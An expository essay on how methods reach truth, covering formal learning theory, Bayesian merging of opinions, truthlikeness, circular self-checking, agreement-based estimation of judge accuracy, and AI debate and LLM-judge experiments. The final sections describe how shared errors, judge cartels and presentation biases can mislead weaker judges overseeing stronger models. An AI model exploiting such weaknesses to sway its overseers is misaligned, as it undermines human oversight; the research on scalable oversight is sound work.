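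Comparing networks can't settle whether the platonic or the relational reading is right as long as both predict the same scores. But if the shared pattern reflects a changing practice, it should change with that practice. Researchers could train networks on texts from different centuries and see which neighbours changed. A realist would expect changes too, because people used to class whales with fish and later learned better. Researchers would therefore need to test whether the newer groupings also better predict things that played no part in forming them, such as the anatomy of a newly discovered whale. If they did, the change would look like learning. Changes without any such gain would favour the relational reading.

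## Methods guaranteed to reach the truth in the long run, and what they assume

Networks can agree because they miss the same things, as the ones trained on materials did. A proof that a method reaches the truth, whatever the truth turns out to be, would be a much better reason to trust it. Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist Mark Gold looked for such proofs in the 1960s, and *formal learning theory* grew out of their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains that researchers in this field take a particular question and a set of ways the world might be, and work out which methods would eventually reach the right answer, rather than trying to describe one rational method for every subject.

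*Formal Learning Theory*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of the Sciences of Learning, illustrates the idea with a game. Someone secretly picks a finite set of whole numbers, such as 7, 8 and 9, and reads out an endless list that contains all of them and nothing else: 7, 7, 9, 9, 7, 8, 8, 7, ... After each number, you have to guess the set. If you always guess the set of numbers you have heard so far, you will be right from some point on, because there are only finitely many to hear. But you will never know you have reached that point, since the next number could be a new one.

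Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2016), in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems*, give exact definitions, which in simplified form are:

- A *possible world* fixes an endless stream of observations and everything else that matters to the question.
- A *question* divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each answer.
- A *method* is a rule that gives an answer after any finite number of observations.
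- A method *converges* in a world if there is some number n such that, after n observations, it always gives the answer that is correct in that world. It *solves* the question if it converges in every possible world.

The number n can differ from world to world, and nobody needs to know what it is.

### Are all ravens black?

An ornithologist looks at one raven after another. She answers "yes, they are all black" until she sees one that isn't, and "no" from then on. If every raven she will ever see is black, she is right from the start. If not, she is right from the first non-black raven onwards. So her method converges to the right answer in every possible world, and she changes her answer at most once.

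Suppose an inquirer will say whether all ravens are black only when the evidence settles the question. He will say "no" if he sees a white raven, but if all ravens are black, he will never answer. He avoids every error but fails to solve the question, because anyone who answers "yes" must do so while that answer could still be wrong.

The ornithologist never learns that she has reached the truth, because even after a million black ravens the next could be white. As William James put it, "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. The answer she eventually settles on depends on the facts, but her belief today doesn't track the truth in Nozick's sense. If there were one white raven that she hadn't seen yet, she would still believe that all ravens were black.

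The guarantee also covers only the ravens she will see. If one white raven stayed hidden from her forever, her observations would be the same as if it didn't exist, so no method could be right in both cases. In *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2022) complains that statisticians, computer scientists and formal epistemologists have said almost nothing to justify the full inference from "all the ravens we have seen are black" to "all ravens are black". He looks for a weaker standard of success that an inquirer could still meet.

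### A question that no method can solve

Suppose the ornithologist now studies swans, and knows that either all but finitely many are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of observations could refute either hypothesis, because any number of black swans might be the exceptions. If she keeps the answer "nearly all white" until an observation contradicts it, she may be wrong for ever. But she will eventually settle on the right answer if she switches whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour, because the exceptions must run out.

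Now write 1 for a white swan and 0 for a black one, and drop the assumption that either colour runs out. Any endless sequence of 0s and 1s is possible, and the question is whether it contains infinitely many 1s. Take any method that converges whenever the correct answer is "no". An opponent who knows the method can defeat it as follows:

1. Supply 0s until the method gives the answer "no". This must happen eventually, because if the 0s went on for ever, "no" would be correct.
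2. Supply a single 1, and then 0s until the method gives "no" again. This must happen too, because a sequence that ends in nothing but 0s has only finitely many 1s.
3. Repeat step 2 for ever.

The finished sequence contains infinitely many 1s, so the correct answer is "yes". But the method gives "no" infinitely often, so it doesn't converge. Therefore, no method can converge in every world.

For example, suppose the method answers "yes" whenever more than a tenth of the digits so far are 1s. The opponent puts 1s in the 2nd place, the 11th place and every tenth place after that. The method then answers "no" at the 10th digit and every tenth digit after that.

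A method that answers "yes" after every 1 and "no" after every 0 will still settle on "no" exactly when "no" is correct, but it won't always settle on "yes" when "yes" is correct.

A claim is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, some finite number of observations will contradict it. It is a general theorem that a method can solve a question exactly when each answer is equivalent to a list of refutable claims joined by "or", where the list may be infinite. "There are finitely many 1s" meets this condition because it means "there are no 1s, or at most one, or at most two", and so on. "There are infinitely many 1s" has no such list if every sequence is possible. It does have one under the original assumption about swans, because it then means "there are no 0s, or at most one, or at most two", and so on. The question is therefore solvable because of the assumption about which sequences are possible.

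*Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (Kelly and Glymour 2022, first published in 1989) applies this theory to the view that science eventually answers every clear question. Peirce hoped for something similar, and the obstacle seemed to be lost evidence, as with the dinosaurs. With the sequence of 1s and 0s, the question is clear and no evidence is ever lost, yet no method is sure to answer it.

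A milder example is measuring a rod more and more finely. No method can settle on the rod's exact length in every possible world, because there are uncountably many lengths and only countably many finite records of measurements for a method to work from. But a method can get as close as anyone likes. It can also give the right answer in the long run to whether the rod is exactly a metre long, by giving "yes" until a measurement rules it out.

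### Learning by revising beliefs

People don't usually follow a rule like the ornithologist's. They find some possibilities more plausible than others, believe the most plausible ones, and revise this ranking when they learn something. In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (2019), Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets compare three ways of doing this:

- *Conditioning* deletes every possibility that conflicts with the new information.
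- *Lexicographic revision* deletes nothing, but ranks every possibility that fits the new information above every one that doesn't.
- *Minimal revision* moves only the most plausible of the possibilities that fit to the top, and leaves the rest of the ranking alone.

A way of revising beliefs is *universal* if it can learn which world is actual whenever any method could. Conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal, as long as the learner hears only truths, eventually hears every truth that anyone could observe, and starts with a suitable ranking. Minimal revision is not universal, so people who change their minds as little as possible will sometimes miss truths that others could find.

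A number game shows why the initial ranking matters. Someone picks a secret number, and you receive true reports such as "it is at most 12" and "it is at most 9". Every true report of this form will eventually arrive. You should guess the highest number that the reports still allow, because once the lowest limit arrives you will be right and stay right. A player who finds low numbers most plausible will guess 0 and never move, since no report of this form can contradict it. (The successful player has to find each number more plausible than all the lower ones, so before the first report there is no number that she finds most plausible. Many theories of belief revision rule out rankings like this.)

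If some reports are false, but only finitely many and each is eventually corrected, lexicographic revision is still universal but conditioning is not, because conditioning on even one false report permanently deletes the actual world.

### When opinions merge

*Bayesians* replace the ranking with probabilities. They begin with a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possibility. After learning E, they change their probability for A to P(A and E)/P(E). Two people can start with very different priors, and critics object that this makes science a matter of taste. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that Bayesians often use in reply.

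QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains the theorem using two agents, one with prior P and the other with prior Q, who watch the same endless stream of data. After n observations, dₙ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same claim about the future. If every claim that has probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, the agent with prior Q must be certain that dₙ will shrink to zero. If exactly the same claims have probability zero under both priors, both agents must be certain that their opinions will merge.

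People whose predictions merge can still agree on something false. To get from agreement to truth, let Q be the real chances that govern the data. The theorem then implies that a person with prior P will almost surely come to predict as well as someone who knew the real chances, provided that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. A simple way to meet this condition is to give the real chances some weight from the start. If P = wQ + (1 − w)R, with w above zero and R representing all the other hypotheses, then P(A) can be zero only if Q(A) is zero.

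Suppose a bent coin lands heads 80% of the time. Ines starts out thinking the chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. Omar considers the same two values but gives 0.8 a probability of only 1%. Tess thinks 0.5 and 0.6 are equally likely and gives every other value zero probability. The coin lands heads 16 times in the first 20 tosses and 80 times in the first 100. The table shows the probability each of them then gives to heads on the next toss.

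| | At the start | After 20 tosses | After 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Omar | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Tess | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

After 20 tosses Omar and Tess make nearly the same prediction, although Omar's prior was harder to shift. But evidence can raise any probability except zero. After 100 tosses Tess is more than 99.9% sure that the chance of heads is 0.6, and further tosses will only make her more confident.

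Spreading her probability evenly over every value from 0 to 1 would correct her prediction for the next toss, but her opinions about the whole future would still never merge with the real chances. Each exact value would get probability zero, so however many tosses she saw, she would give no probability to the share of heads settling at exactly 0.8, even though it almost surely will. *Compatible measures and merging* (1996) studies a weaker kind of merging that concerns only the near future, which is all that most forecasters need.

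A Bayesian therefore has to give a positive probability to the truth, or something close enough to it, before seeing the evidence. This is demanding, since nobody in 1700 did so for quantum mechanics. Reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of" doesn't help much, because that hypothesis makes no predictions to test.

### Belot's complaint

Bayesians also have to be confident about their own prospects. Suppose the answer to a question depends only on the endless sequence of data. Then a Bayesian must be certain, before she has seen any of it, that her probability for the correct answer will approach one. *Pride and Probability* traces results of this kind to Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s. Many Bayesians are proud of them, but Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that they make a kind of arrogance compulsory. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

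Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s. A Bayesian thinks that it either tosses a fair coin forever, or does so until some unknown point and then prints only 0s. She gives each possible stopping point some probability. An opponent can print 0s until she thinks the coin tossing has probably stopped, then print a single 1, and repeat this forever. The sequence will then contain infinitely many 1s, but she will repeatedly doubt that it does. She can understand this, yet her prior gives a total probability of zero to the sequences on which she fails.

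Belot points out that failures like this can be *typical* in a topological sense. Suppose two players take turns extending a sequence by as many digits as they like. A property is typical if the second player can ensure that the finished sequence has it, whatever the first player does. The second player can always add 0s until the Bayesian doubts and then add a 1, so the Bayesian's failure is typical.

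Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that Belot's standard defeats itself because it requires extreme opinions, for example about the long-run frequency of 1s. In the two-player game, the second player can always add enough 0s to bring the share of 1s close to zero and then enough 1s to bring it close to one, so it is typical for the share never to settle. Anyone who treated the typical as certain would have to be sure, before tossing a coin, that the share of heads will swing back and forth forever. Kadane and colleagues think modesty means letting new evidence resolve disputes, and they use Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to explain how it can.

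The reply gives a good reason not to treat what is typical as probable. But the Bayesian still can't express even a slight doubt about whether she will succeed, which was the original discomfort.

Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016) shows how she could. The theorems assume *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians reject this rule. Suppose one of them gives the machine a 50% chance of eventually stopping the coin tosses, but gives each particular stopping point a probability of zero. Any finite string of digits is then equally probable whether or not the machine will eventually stop. His probability therefore stays at 50% whatever he sees, and he knows in advance that it will. This makes him humble, but he would still be undecided after a million 0s in a row, which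 seems worse than being a little arrogant.

Belot's complaint has much less force when some method can solve the question. A Bayesian who gives "all the ravens I will see are black" any positive probability will converge in every possible world, so she is right to be certain that she will. John Earman conjectured that whenever a reliable method exists, a reliable Bayesian method does too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cory Juhl has proved this for cases with only two possible observations, such as 0 and 1, and the general case is open. The arrogance Belot objects to is most troubling for questions such as whether there are infinitely many 1s, where no method could warrant that much confidence.

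### Green emeralds and grue ones

All of these guarantees depend on a set of possibilities, which someone has to describe in some language. A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman seems to show that the choice of language matters a great deal. In a slightly simplified version, an emerald is *grue* if it is one of the first ten examined and is green, or is not one of them and is blue. If the first ten are all green, they are also all grue. The puzzle is why we should then conclude that all emeralds are green, and expect the eleventh to be green, rather than conclude that all are grue and expect it to be blue.

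We can't dismiss "grue" as artificial because it mentions a change of colour, since which words mention a change depends on the language we start with. Suppose some people grow up with "grue" and "bleen", which means blue for the first ten and green afterwards. To them, our word "green" involves a change, because a green thing is grue if it is among the first ten and bleen otherwise.

Learning theorists have an answer that doesn't favour either vocabulary. There is a version of "grue" for each number, so call the one above grue-10. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue-n for some n. Someone who says "all green" until a blue emerald turns up, and then switches to the version of "grue" that fits, will eventually settle on the truth, whichever of these hypotheses is true. Someone who always expects the next emerald to be blue will never reach "all green", even if that is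 true. People who speak of grue and bleen would have to agree, though they would state the rule in other words.

Convergence alone allows some odd behaviour. A person could expect blue emeralds for the first million observations, then switch to the sensible rule, and still converge. Learning theorists therefore also count changes of mind. The sensible rule needs at most one. A person who starts with "all grue-3" may need two, because a fourth green emerald would refute it and a blue one could still appear after he moves to "all green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Oliver Schulte that anyone who wants to minimise changes of mind can't project any colour except green from a sample of green emeralds.

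This answer depends on which sequences are possible, not on the words used to describe them. Suppose we knew the emeralds would turn blue after the tenth, and wondered only whether they would go back to green later. By the same reasoning, we should then conclude "all grue-10" after seeing ten green ones. Ernie and Maxi can describe the same set of possibilities in their different ways and will converge together. They don't need the one correct ontology for this, but the truth has to be among the possibilities their languages can describe.

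In particle physics, Schulte studied a method for finding conservation laws that chooses laws allowing every reaction physicists have observed between particles and forbidding as many others as possible. Its predictions agree exactly with those of the conservation laws in the Standard Model, such as the conservation of electric charge and of baryon number (a count of particles such as protons and neutrons). But any reaction that conserves charge and baryon number also conserves charge and the sum of the two, and vice versa, so both pairs of laws forbid the same reactions. The method therefore converges on which reactions can happen, but we cannot determine from the data which quantities are basic.

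### Being nearly right

Scientists rarely get things exactly right, so realists would like to say that false theories can get closer to the truth. There are eight planets, and someone who thinks there are nine seems closer to the truth than someone who thinks there are nine billion. Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false ones without fewer true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller each proved that on this definition no false theory is closer to the truth than any other false theory. Tichý suggested counting a theory's errors instead, but Miller then found a problem with that too.

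The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) sets out Miller's example. Suppose that the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. Theory A is that it is cold, rainy and windy, which is one error. Theory B is that it is cold, dry and still, which is three. (Here "cold" just means "not hot".) Now imagine people who have a word for "hot" but none for "rainy" or "windy". They describe the weather with two other words:

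- *minnesotan*, which means "hot if and only if rainy"
- *arizonan*, which means "hot if and only if windy".

| | In our words | Errors | In their words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Theory A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

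Theory A is nearly right in our language and completely wrong in theirs, and theory B is the reverse. We can't object that their words are defined in terms of ours, because they can define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan". The same theories are true in both languages, but how close a false theory is to the truth depends on the choice of words if we measure closeness by counting errors.

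Many realists reply that "rainy" picks out a real feature of the world and "minnesotan" doesn't, much as Sider holds that one ontology is best. David Armstrong thought that we learn from developed science which features are real, and that our best guess is the ones named by the basic terms of our best physics. The main objection is that this reply makes closeness to the truth very hard to estimate. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. Theory A differs from the theory that it is cold, dry and windy only about the rain, so we can conclude that theory A is closer to the truth if we know that our words are the privileged ones. Otherwise we can't, because in the other language theory A has three errors and its rival has two. A realist can answer that we might find evidence about which features are real, for example by finding out which ones cause things. That seems reasonable for rain and wind,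 but they are easy cases, and it is much less clear what would count as evidence at the frontier of physics.

Tichý replied that the two languages don't really translate into each other. In ours, hot, rainy and windy weather is one step away from cold, rainy and windy weather, while in theirs the corresponding descriptions are three steps apart. If these distances are part of what the descriptions mean, then the descriptions mean different things. This avoids the contradiction but has serious drawbacks. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as the basic quantities or with mass and momentum, and on Tichý's view these might be different theories. Two groups of forecasters could also see the same sky and make corresponding forecasts, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

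A pragmatist could let people's purposes decide which errors matter. A farmer whose crop withers on hot, dry days and rots on cold, wet ones wants to know whether the day will be minnesotan, even if she has never heard the word. Theory B gets this right and theory A gets it wrong, so for her theory B's error is less serious. Most people care more about not getting wet, so for them theory B's error is worse. This answer makes sense of "nearly right" without a privileged vocabulary, but it makes being nearly right relative to someone's purposes.

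Probabilities offer another partial solution. A forecaster who gave the actual weather a probability of 90% did better than one who gave it 10%, and translation can't reverse this, because the actual weather has the same probability however we describe it. Blackwell and Dubins's measure of disagreement has the same advantage, since it covers every claim that either language can express. But grading forecasters by the probability they gave to the truth ignores how they distributed the remaining probability. A forecaster who gives 10% to the truth and 90% to theory A gets the same grade as one who gives the 90% to theory B instead. Anyone who thinks one of them was less wrong still has to say which errors are smaller.

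## Judging a method or a source without an answer key

To grade a weather forecaster, we have to find out what the weather turned out to be. For many questions, nobody can find out the answer at all, or can't find it out in time to matter, yet people still think some ways of answering them are better than others.

Ben Ihrig, who has written about ontology and AI alignment, uses the term *universal ontology* for concepts that can draw on all information about the universe, whereas a person's own concepts can draw only on what that person perceives. One of his readers objected that positing a universal ontology is of little use, because we can't access it and we manage to judge beliefs and methods anyway. Ihrig replied that a universal ontology defines success. A method for telling how many apples are in a basket succeeds if its answers match what is in the basket, and we can state this standard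 even when we can't check whether a method meets it.

Ihrig asked for a subject in which people can judge methods without correct answers to compare with, and the reader offered two. One was ethics. In a competition called the Ethics Bowl, teams answer questions such as how to settle the competing claims of groups of scientists to ancient Roman lead. They must defend their answers, but the judges have no list of correct ones. The other was forecasting human society 10,000 years from now. We can test a forecasting method on past events, but nobody alive today will be able to check that forecast.

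Ihrig thinks that in both cases we compare the method with our own model of the world, and hope that our model is good enough. If a long and clever argument concludes that you should kill a stranger in the street, we reject the argument because of its conclusion. This works less well for the distant future, about which we have few firm beliefs. There we can only compare an AI's way of forecasting with our own, which we learned by predicting ordinary things and finding out whether we were right. Ihrig points out that this can fail in two ways:

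- The world in which people learned to forecast may be too unlike the next 10,000 years for its lessons to apply.
- People may misjudge methods even for the world they know, and give a low rating to one that would have done well there.

The two of them were mostly answering different questions. Ihrig was explaining what it is for a method to succeed, and his reader wanted to know how anyone recognises success. Ihrig's standard also requires less than a universal ontology. The forecast that people will be living on Earth in 10,000 years is right if people are living there then, and Ernie and Maxi could both make that forecast although they count objects differently. (Ethics is harder, because the standard applies only if there are facts about what is right. Ihrig himself calls it an odd example.)

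### Which comes first, the answers or the method

How to judge a method or source without an answer key is a version of an ancient puzzle, the *problem of the criterion*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* states it as two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? We seem to need a method to pick out the truths, but also some truths to pick out a good method.

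Roderick Chisholm, who revived the problem in the twentieth century, thought there were three responses. A *particularist* begins with some particular truths and uses them to assess methods, as Ihrig does when he rejects the argument for killing a stranger. A *methodist* begins with a method and accepts whatever it delivers. A *sceptic* holds that we can't answer either question before the other, so we can't answer them at all.

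Chisholm thought that all three beg the question, including the sceptic, who assumes that neither question has an independent answer. He preferred particularism. He objected that methodism begins with a sweeping rule and no reason to accept it, and that its empiricist form ends by denying much of what we obviously know. But his positive argument for particularism was that we do know many things, which is what a particularist assumes.

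Other philosophers think we can start with both particular beliefs and methods, and revise whichever fits worst with the rest. Someone might first trust a thermometer because it agrees with her hand, then trust it over her hand once she notices that the same water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. This seems to be how people proceed, and it explains how we can correct both a method and the beliefs we used to choose it. The approach doesn't guarantee truth, because a set of errors can fit together well. It also needs some fairly firm beliefs to start from, which we lack about the distant future.

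### Using a gauge to check itself

One way to get a perfect record without an answer key is to let a method mark its own work. Jonathan Vogel's example of this, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes, is about a driver called Roxanne. Her car has a reliable petrol gauge, but she doesn't know that it is reliable. She decides to find out:

1. She looks at the gauge, sees that it reads "full", and believes that the tank is full.
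2. She concludes that on this occasion the gauge was right.
3. She does this many times, with many different readings.
4. She infers that the gauge is reliable, because it has been right every time.

Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. It is awkward for reliabilists, who think people can gain knowledge from a reliable process without first knowing that it is reliable. The gauge, Roxanne's eyes and her reasoning are all reliable, so reliabilists seem to have to agree that she now knows her gauge is reliable, although she hasn't really tested it.

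William Alston argued that we can't entirely avoid this kind of circle. To check whether our senses are reliable, we have to find out how often they have been right, and we can do that only by using them. He thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if our senses are in fact reliable, but he added that the same is true of a crystal ball. Since the argument can be made for any source, good or bad, it doesn't help us choose between them.

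Stewart Cohen suggested that the mistake is to let a source give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. If we forbid this, Roxanne can't take her first step. But then we can't use any source until we know it is reliable, and to find that out we need to know some truths, which have to come from a source. This is the problem of the criterion again. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution is completely satisfactory, though most philosophers would rather make knowledge too easy than make it impossible.

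Whatever we decide about knowledge, Roxanne's procedure is worthless as a test, for the same reason as the record of the man who counted every alarm as a fire. She would do better to fill the tank at a pump that displays how many litres she has bought. She would have to trust the pump, and a sceptic could question that too. But unlike her own procedure, the pump could have shown that the gauge was wrong. If we can't avoid relying on some source, we can at least rely on several that can contradict one another.

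### What agreement can reveal

Under the right conditions, we can use how often several sources agree to work out how accurate each one is, not just whether one of them is wrong. We can do this without knowing any of the correct answers.

Suppose that three doctors examine the same large set of scans and say whether each shows a tumour. Nobody has done any biopsies. Doctor i is right with probability pᵢ, whether or not there is a tumour, and the doctors' errors are independent, so that one doctor's mistake on a scan doesn't make another's more likely. Two doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate is therefore

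Aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ),

which we can rearrange as

2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

Three doctors give us three such equations and three unknown accuracies. To find the first doctor's accuracy, we multiply the two equations that involve her and divide by the third:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

Suppose doctors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the scans, doctors 1 and 3 on 66%, and doctors 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so the first doctor's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for the second doctor and 0.7 for the third.

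A square root can also be negative. Doctors with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree exactly as often as doctors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so we have to assume that the doctors do better than chance. That is usually a safe assumption about doctors, but we can't check it from the agreement rates.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) proves a more general result, which allows a judge to be better at spotting tumours than at ruling them out. Each judge's score is its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on scans with a tumour and on scans without one. If tumours are rare, a doctor who never reports one will be right about most scans but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. How strongly two judges' answers vary together depends on the judges only through the product of their scores, so we can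 still rank them. With a limited number of scans the ranking is approximate, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of scans.

The same information helps combine the answers. Parisi and colleagues give more weight to doctors who appear more accurate, whereas a majority vote counts every doctor equally. On simulated and real data, the combined answers were typically better than those of most individual judges.

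In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed estimating the correct answers and the judges' error rates together. The method usually starts by guessing the answers, often by majority vote. It then works out how often each judge departs from these guesses, uses those error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats. Each round makes the judges' observed answers more probable under the model, but the process can settle on a poor solution if the first guesses were bad.

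These methods start from an assumption about errors rather than from known answers or a trusted doctor. They therefore seem to escape the problem of the criterion, but their results depend heavily on that assumption.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Suppose doctors 2 and 3 trained at the same hospital and learned to misread the same kind of shadow. Their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.7, but they are wrong together on 15% of the scans, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. They therefore agree on 80% of the scans. If we know nothing about the hospital and use the same formula, we get the last column of this table.

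| | True accuracy | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if doctors 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Doctor 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Doctor 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The best doctor now looks like the worst because the formula penalizes her for disagreeing with the other two, including when she is right and they are both wrong.

We can't detect this from three agreement rates, because three accuracies can usually account for them. With a fourth doctor, we can test whether all the errors are independent. If they are, then multiplying 2A − 1 for doctors 1 and 2 by 2A − 1 for doctors 3 and 4, where A is a pair's agreement rate, must give the same result as pairing the doctors in either of the other two ways. Suppose the fourth doctor's accuracy is 0.75 and her errors are independent of everyone else's. Two of the pairings then give 0.096,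 but the one that pairs doctors 2 and 3 gives 0.24, so the errors can't all be independent.

But we can't tell from the check which doctors share errors. The same agreement rates would arise if doctors 2 and 3 were independent and doctors 1 and 4 shared errors, in which case doctor 2 really would be the best. To choose between these explanations, we would need other evidence, such as where the doctors trained.

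Parisi and colleagues study a case in which some of the judges form a *cartel* that tries to push the result towards a false set of answers. A small cartel leaves a recognisable trace in the pattern of agreement, and their weighted vote is less affected by it than a majority vote is. But if *every* judge followed the same false set of answers, each with some independent errors, the pattern would look the same as if they were all following the truth. Agreement can therefore show that several judges are tracking the same thing, but not that the thing is the truth. In this case, the formula would give how accurately each judge follows the false answers.

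This matters because people increasingly use AI systems to grade the work of other AI systems. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible juries of three from a set of five language models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. A jury whose members make different mistakes might do better, but to choose one we would need to know which questions each model gets wrong, and we don't know that without an answer key.

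*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took cases that a specialised grading model had confidently graded wrong and gave them to three stronger language models. In 82 of the 83 cases that all three graded, their middle verdict was the same wrong answer. "Wrong" here means different from the answer key, so some of the mistakes may be in the key. The judges' agreement can't settle this, because they could agree either because the key was wrong or because they shared a misunderstanding.

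### When the majority is wrong

Some questions mislead most people in the same way. Suppose we ask a crowd whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and 60% choose Sydney. Drazen Prelec's *surprisingly popular* rule can recover the right answer if we also ask everyone how many people they expect to choose each city. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than the crowd predicted.

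In this invented example, 40% of people choose Canberra, and only 10% would have chosen it if Sydney had been the capital. Suppose people know both figures and can be unsure only about which city is the capital. Someone certain that it is Sydney will predict that 10% choose Canberra, someone certain that it is Canberra will predict 40%, and everyone else will predict something in between. So unless everyone is certain of the truth, the average prediction must be below 40%. Canberra's actual share is then higher than predicted, so the rule picks it.

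The rule therefore lets a well-informed minority win without anyone having to identify its members. But it requires people to know roughly how opinion would differ if the facts were different, which is often unrealistic. Suppose 10% of people believe the Moon landings were faked, and most of the others think only 5% do. "Faked" is then surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it. The rule also doesn't help with questions nobody is well informed about, such as what society will be like in 10,000 years.

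### Debates in front of a judge who knows less

We could have people argue for their opinions instead of counting how many hold each one. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a version of this for AI, in which two equally capable systems defend opposite answers to a question. A person or weaker AI that knows less than either system then judges who is right. The researchers hoped that lies would be easier to refute than to defend, so the honest side would tend to win even when the judge could not have answered the question alone.

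*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the mixed results of the 2024 debate experiments. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues found small benefits or none when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Some of the success in Khan and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages, which doesn't show that a judge can tell good arguments from bad ones.

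Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people who already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Sometimes two copies of a language model argued for opposite verdicts. At other times one copy argued for a verdict the researchers had assigned at random, which they call *consultancy*. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2% before it. After a consultancy, they were right 60.0% of the time, slightly less often than before it.

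The single adviser did the most damage when it argued against people who had been right, about half of whom ended up with the wrong answer. But an adviser who has to defend a random answer is a weak baseline, since anyone who always believed it would be right half the time. The comparison shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side chosen by a coin toss, but not that debate is better than asking one adviser for its honest opinion.

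Elasky and colleagues used a fairer comparison. One model wrote a computer program or solved a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate condition, a critic first agreed or disagreed with the answer, and no model had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen. The critic helped with three of the five combinations of models they tried, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no difference with the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two combinations, the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as testimony and summarise it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's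 opening statement.

Debates seem to help people judge more accurately than they help weaker AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not much better than tossing a coin, while questioning a single adviser didn't help. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

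The AI judges in the same study started out much more accurate when the researchers had not given them false beliefs, so they had less to gain from debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, made no significant difference to most of the other commercial models, and clearly harmed one small open model. Letting AI judges discuss the debate with each other could also reduce accuracy. In groups of three copies of one model, judges in the minority were about three times as likely to change their answer as those in the majority. When the group had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Groups of seven that mixed different models improved after discussion, as we would expect if their mistakes were less alike.

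Things unrelated to the truth can also sway a judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only how one side presented its case moved people's verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right.

### What carries over when nobody has the answers

In all of these experiments, the judge lacked the answers but the researchers had them, so the researchers could tell that debate helped. If nobody had known the answers, a debate won by the honest side would have looked the same as one won by the better speaker.

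We therefore learn a lot from the experiments about Ihrig's worry that people may misjudge methods even in the world they know, but much less about Ihrig's other worry, that a method that works where we can check it may fail where we can't.

Several of the findings that would help us to trust a debate also depend on having the answers. Carro and colleagues found that people who were very confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% of people overall. We could use this to decide whose verdicts to trust on a new question, but we know that confidence was a good sign only because someone had an answer key for the old questions. The same is true of Elasky and colleagues' advice to check beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge. (Their other condition is easier to check, since we can read the transcript and see whether the judge tested the critic's claims.)

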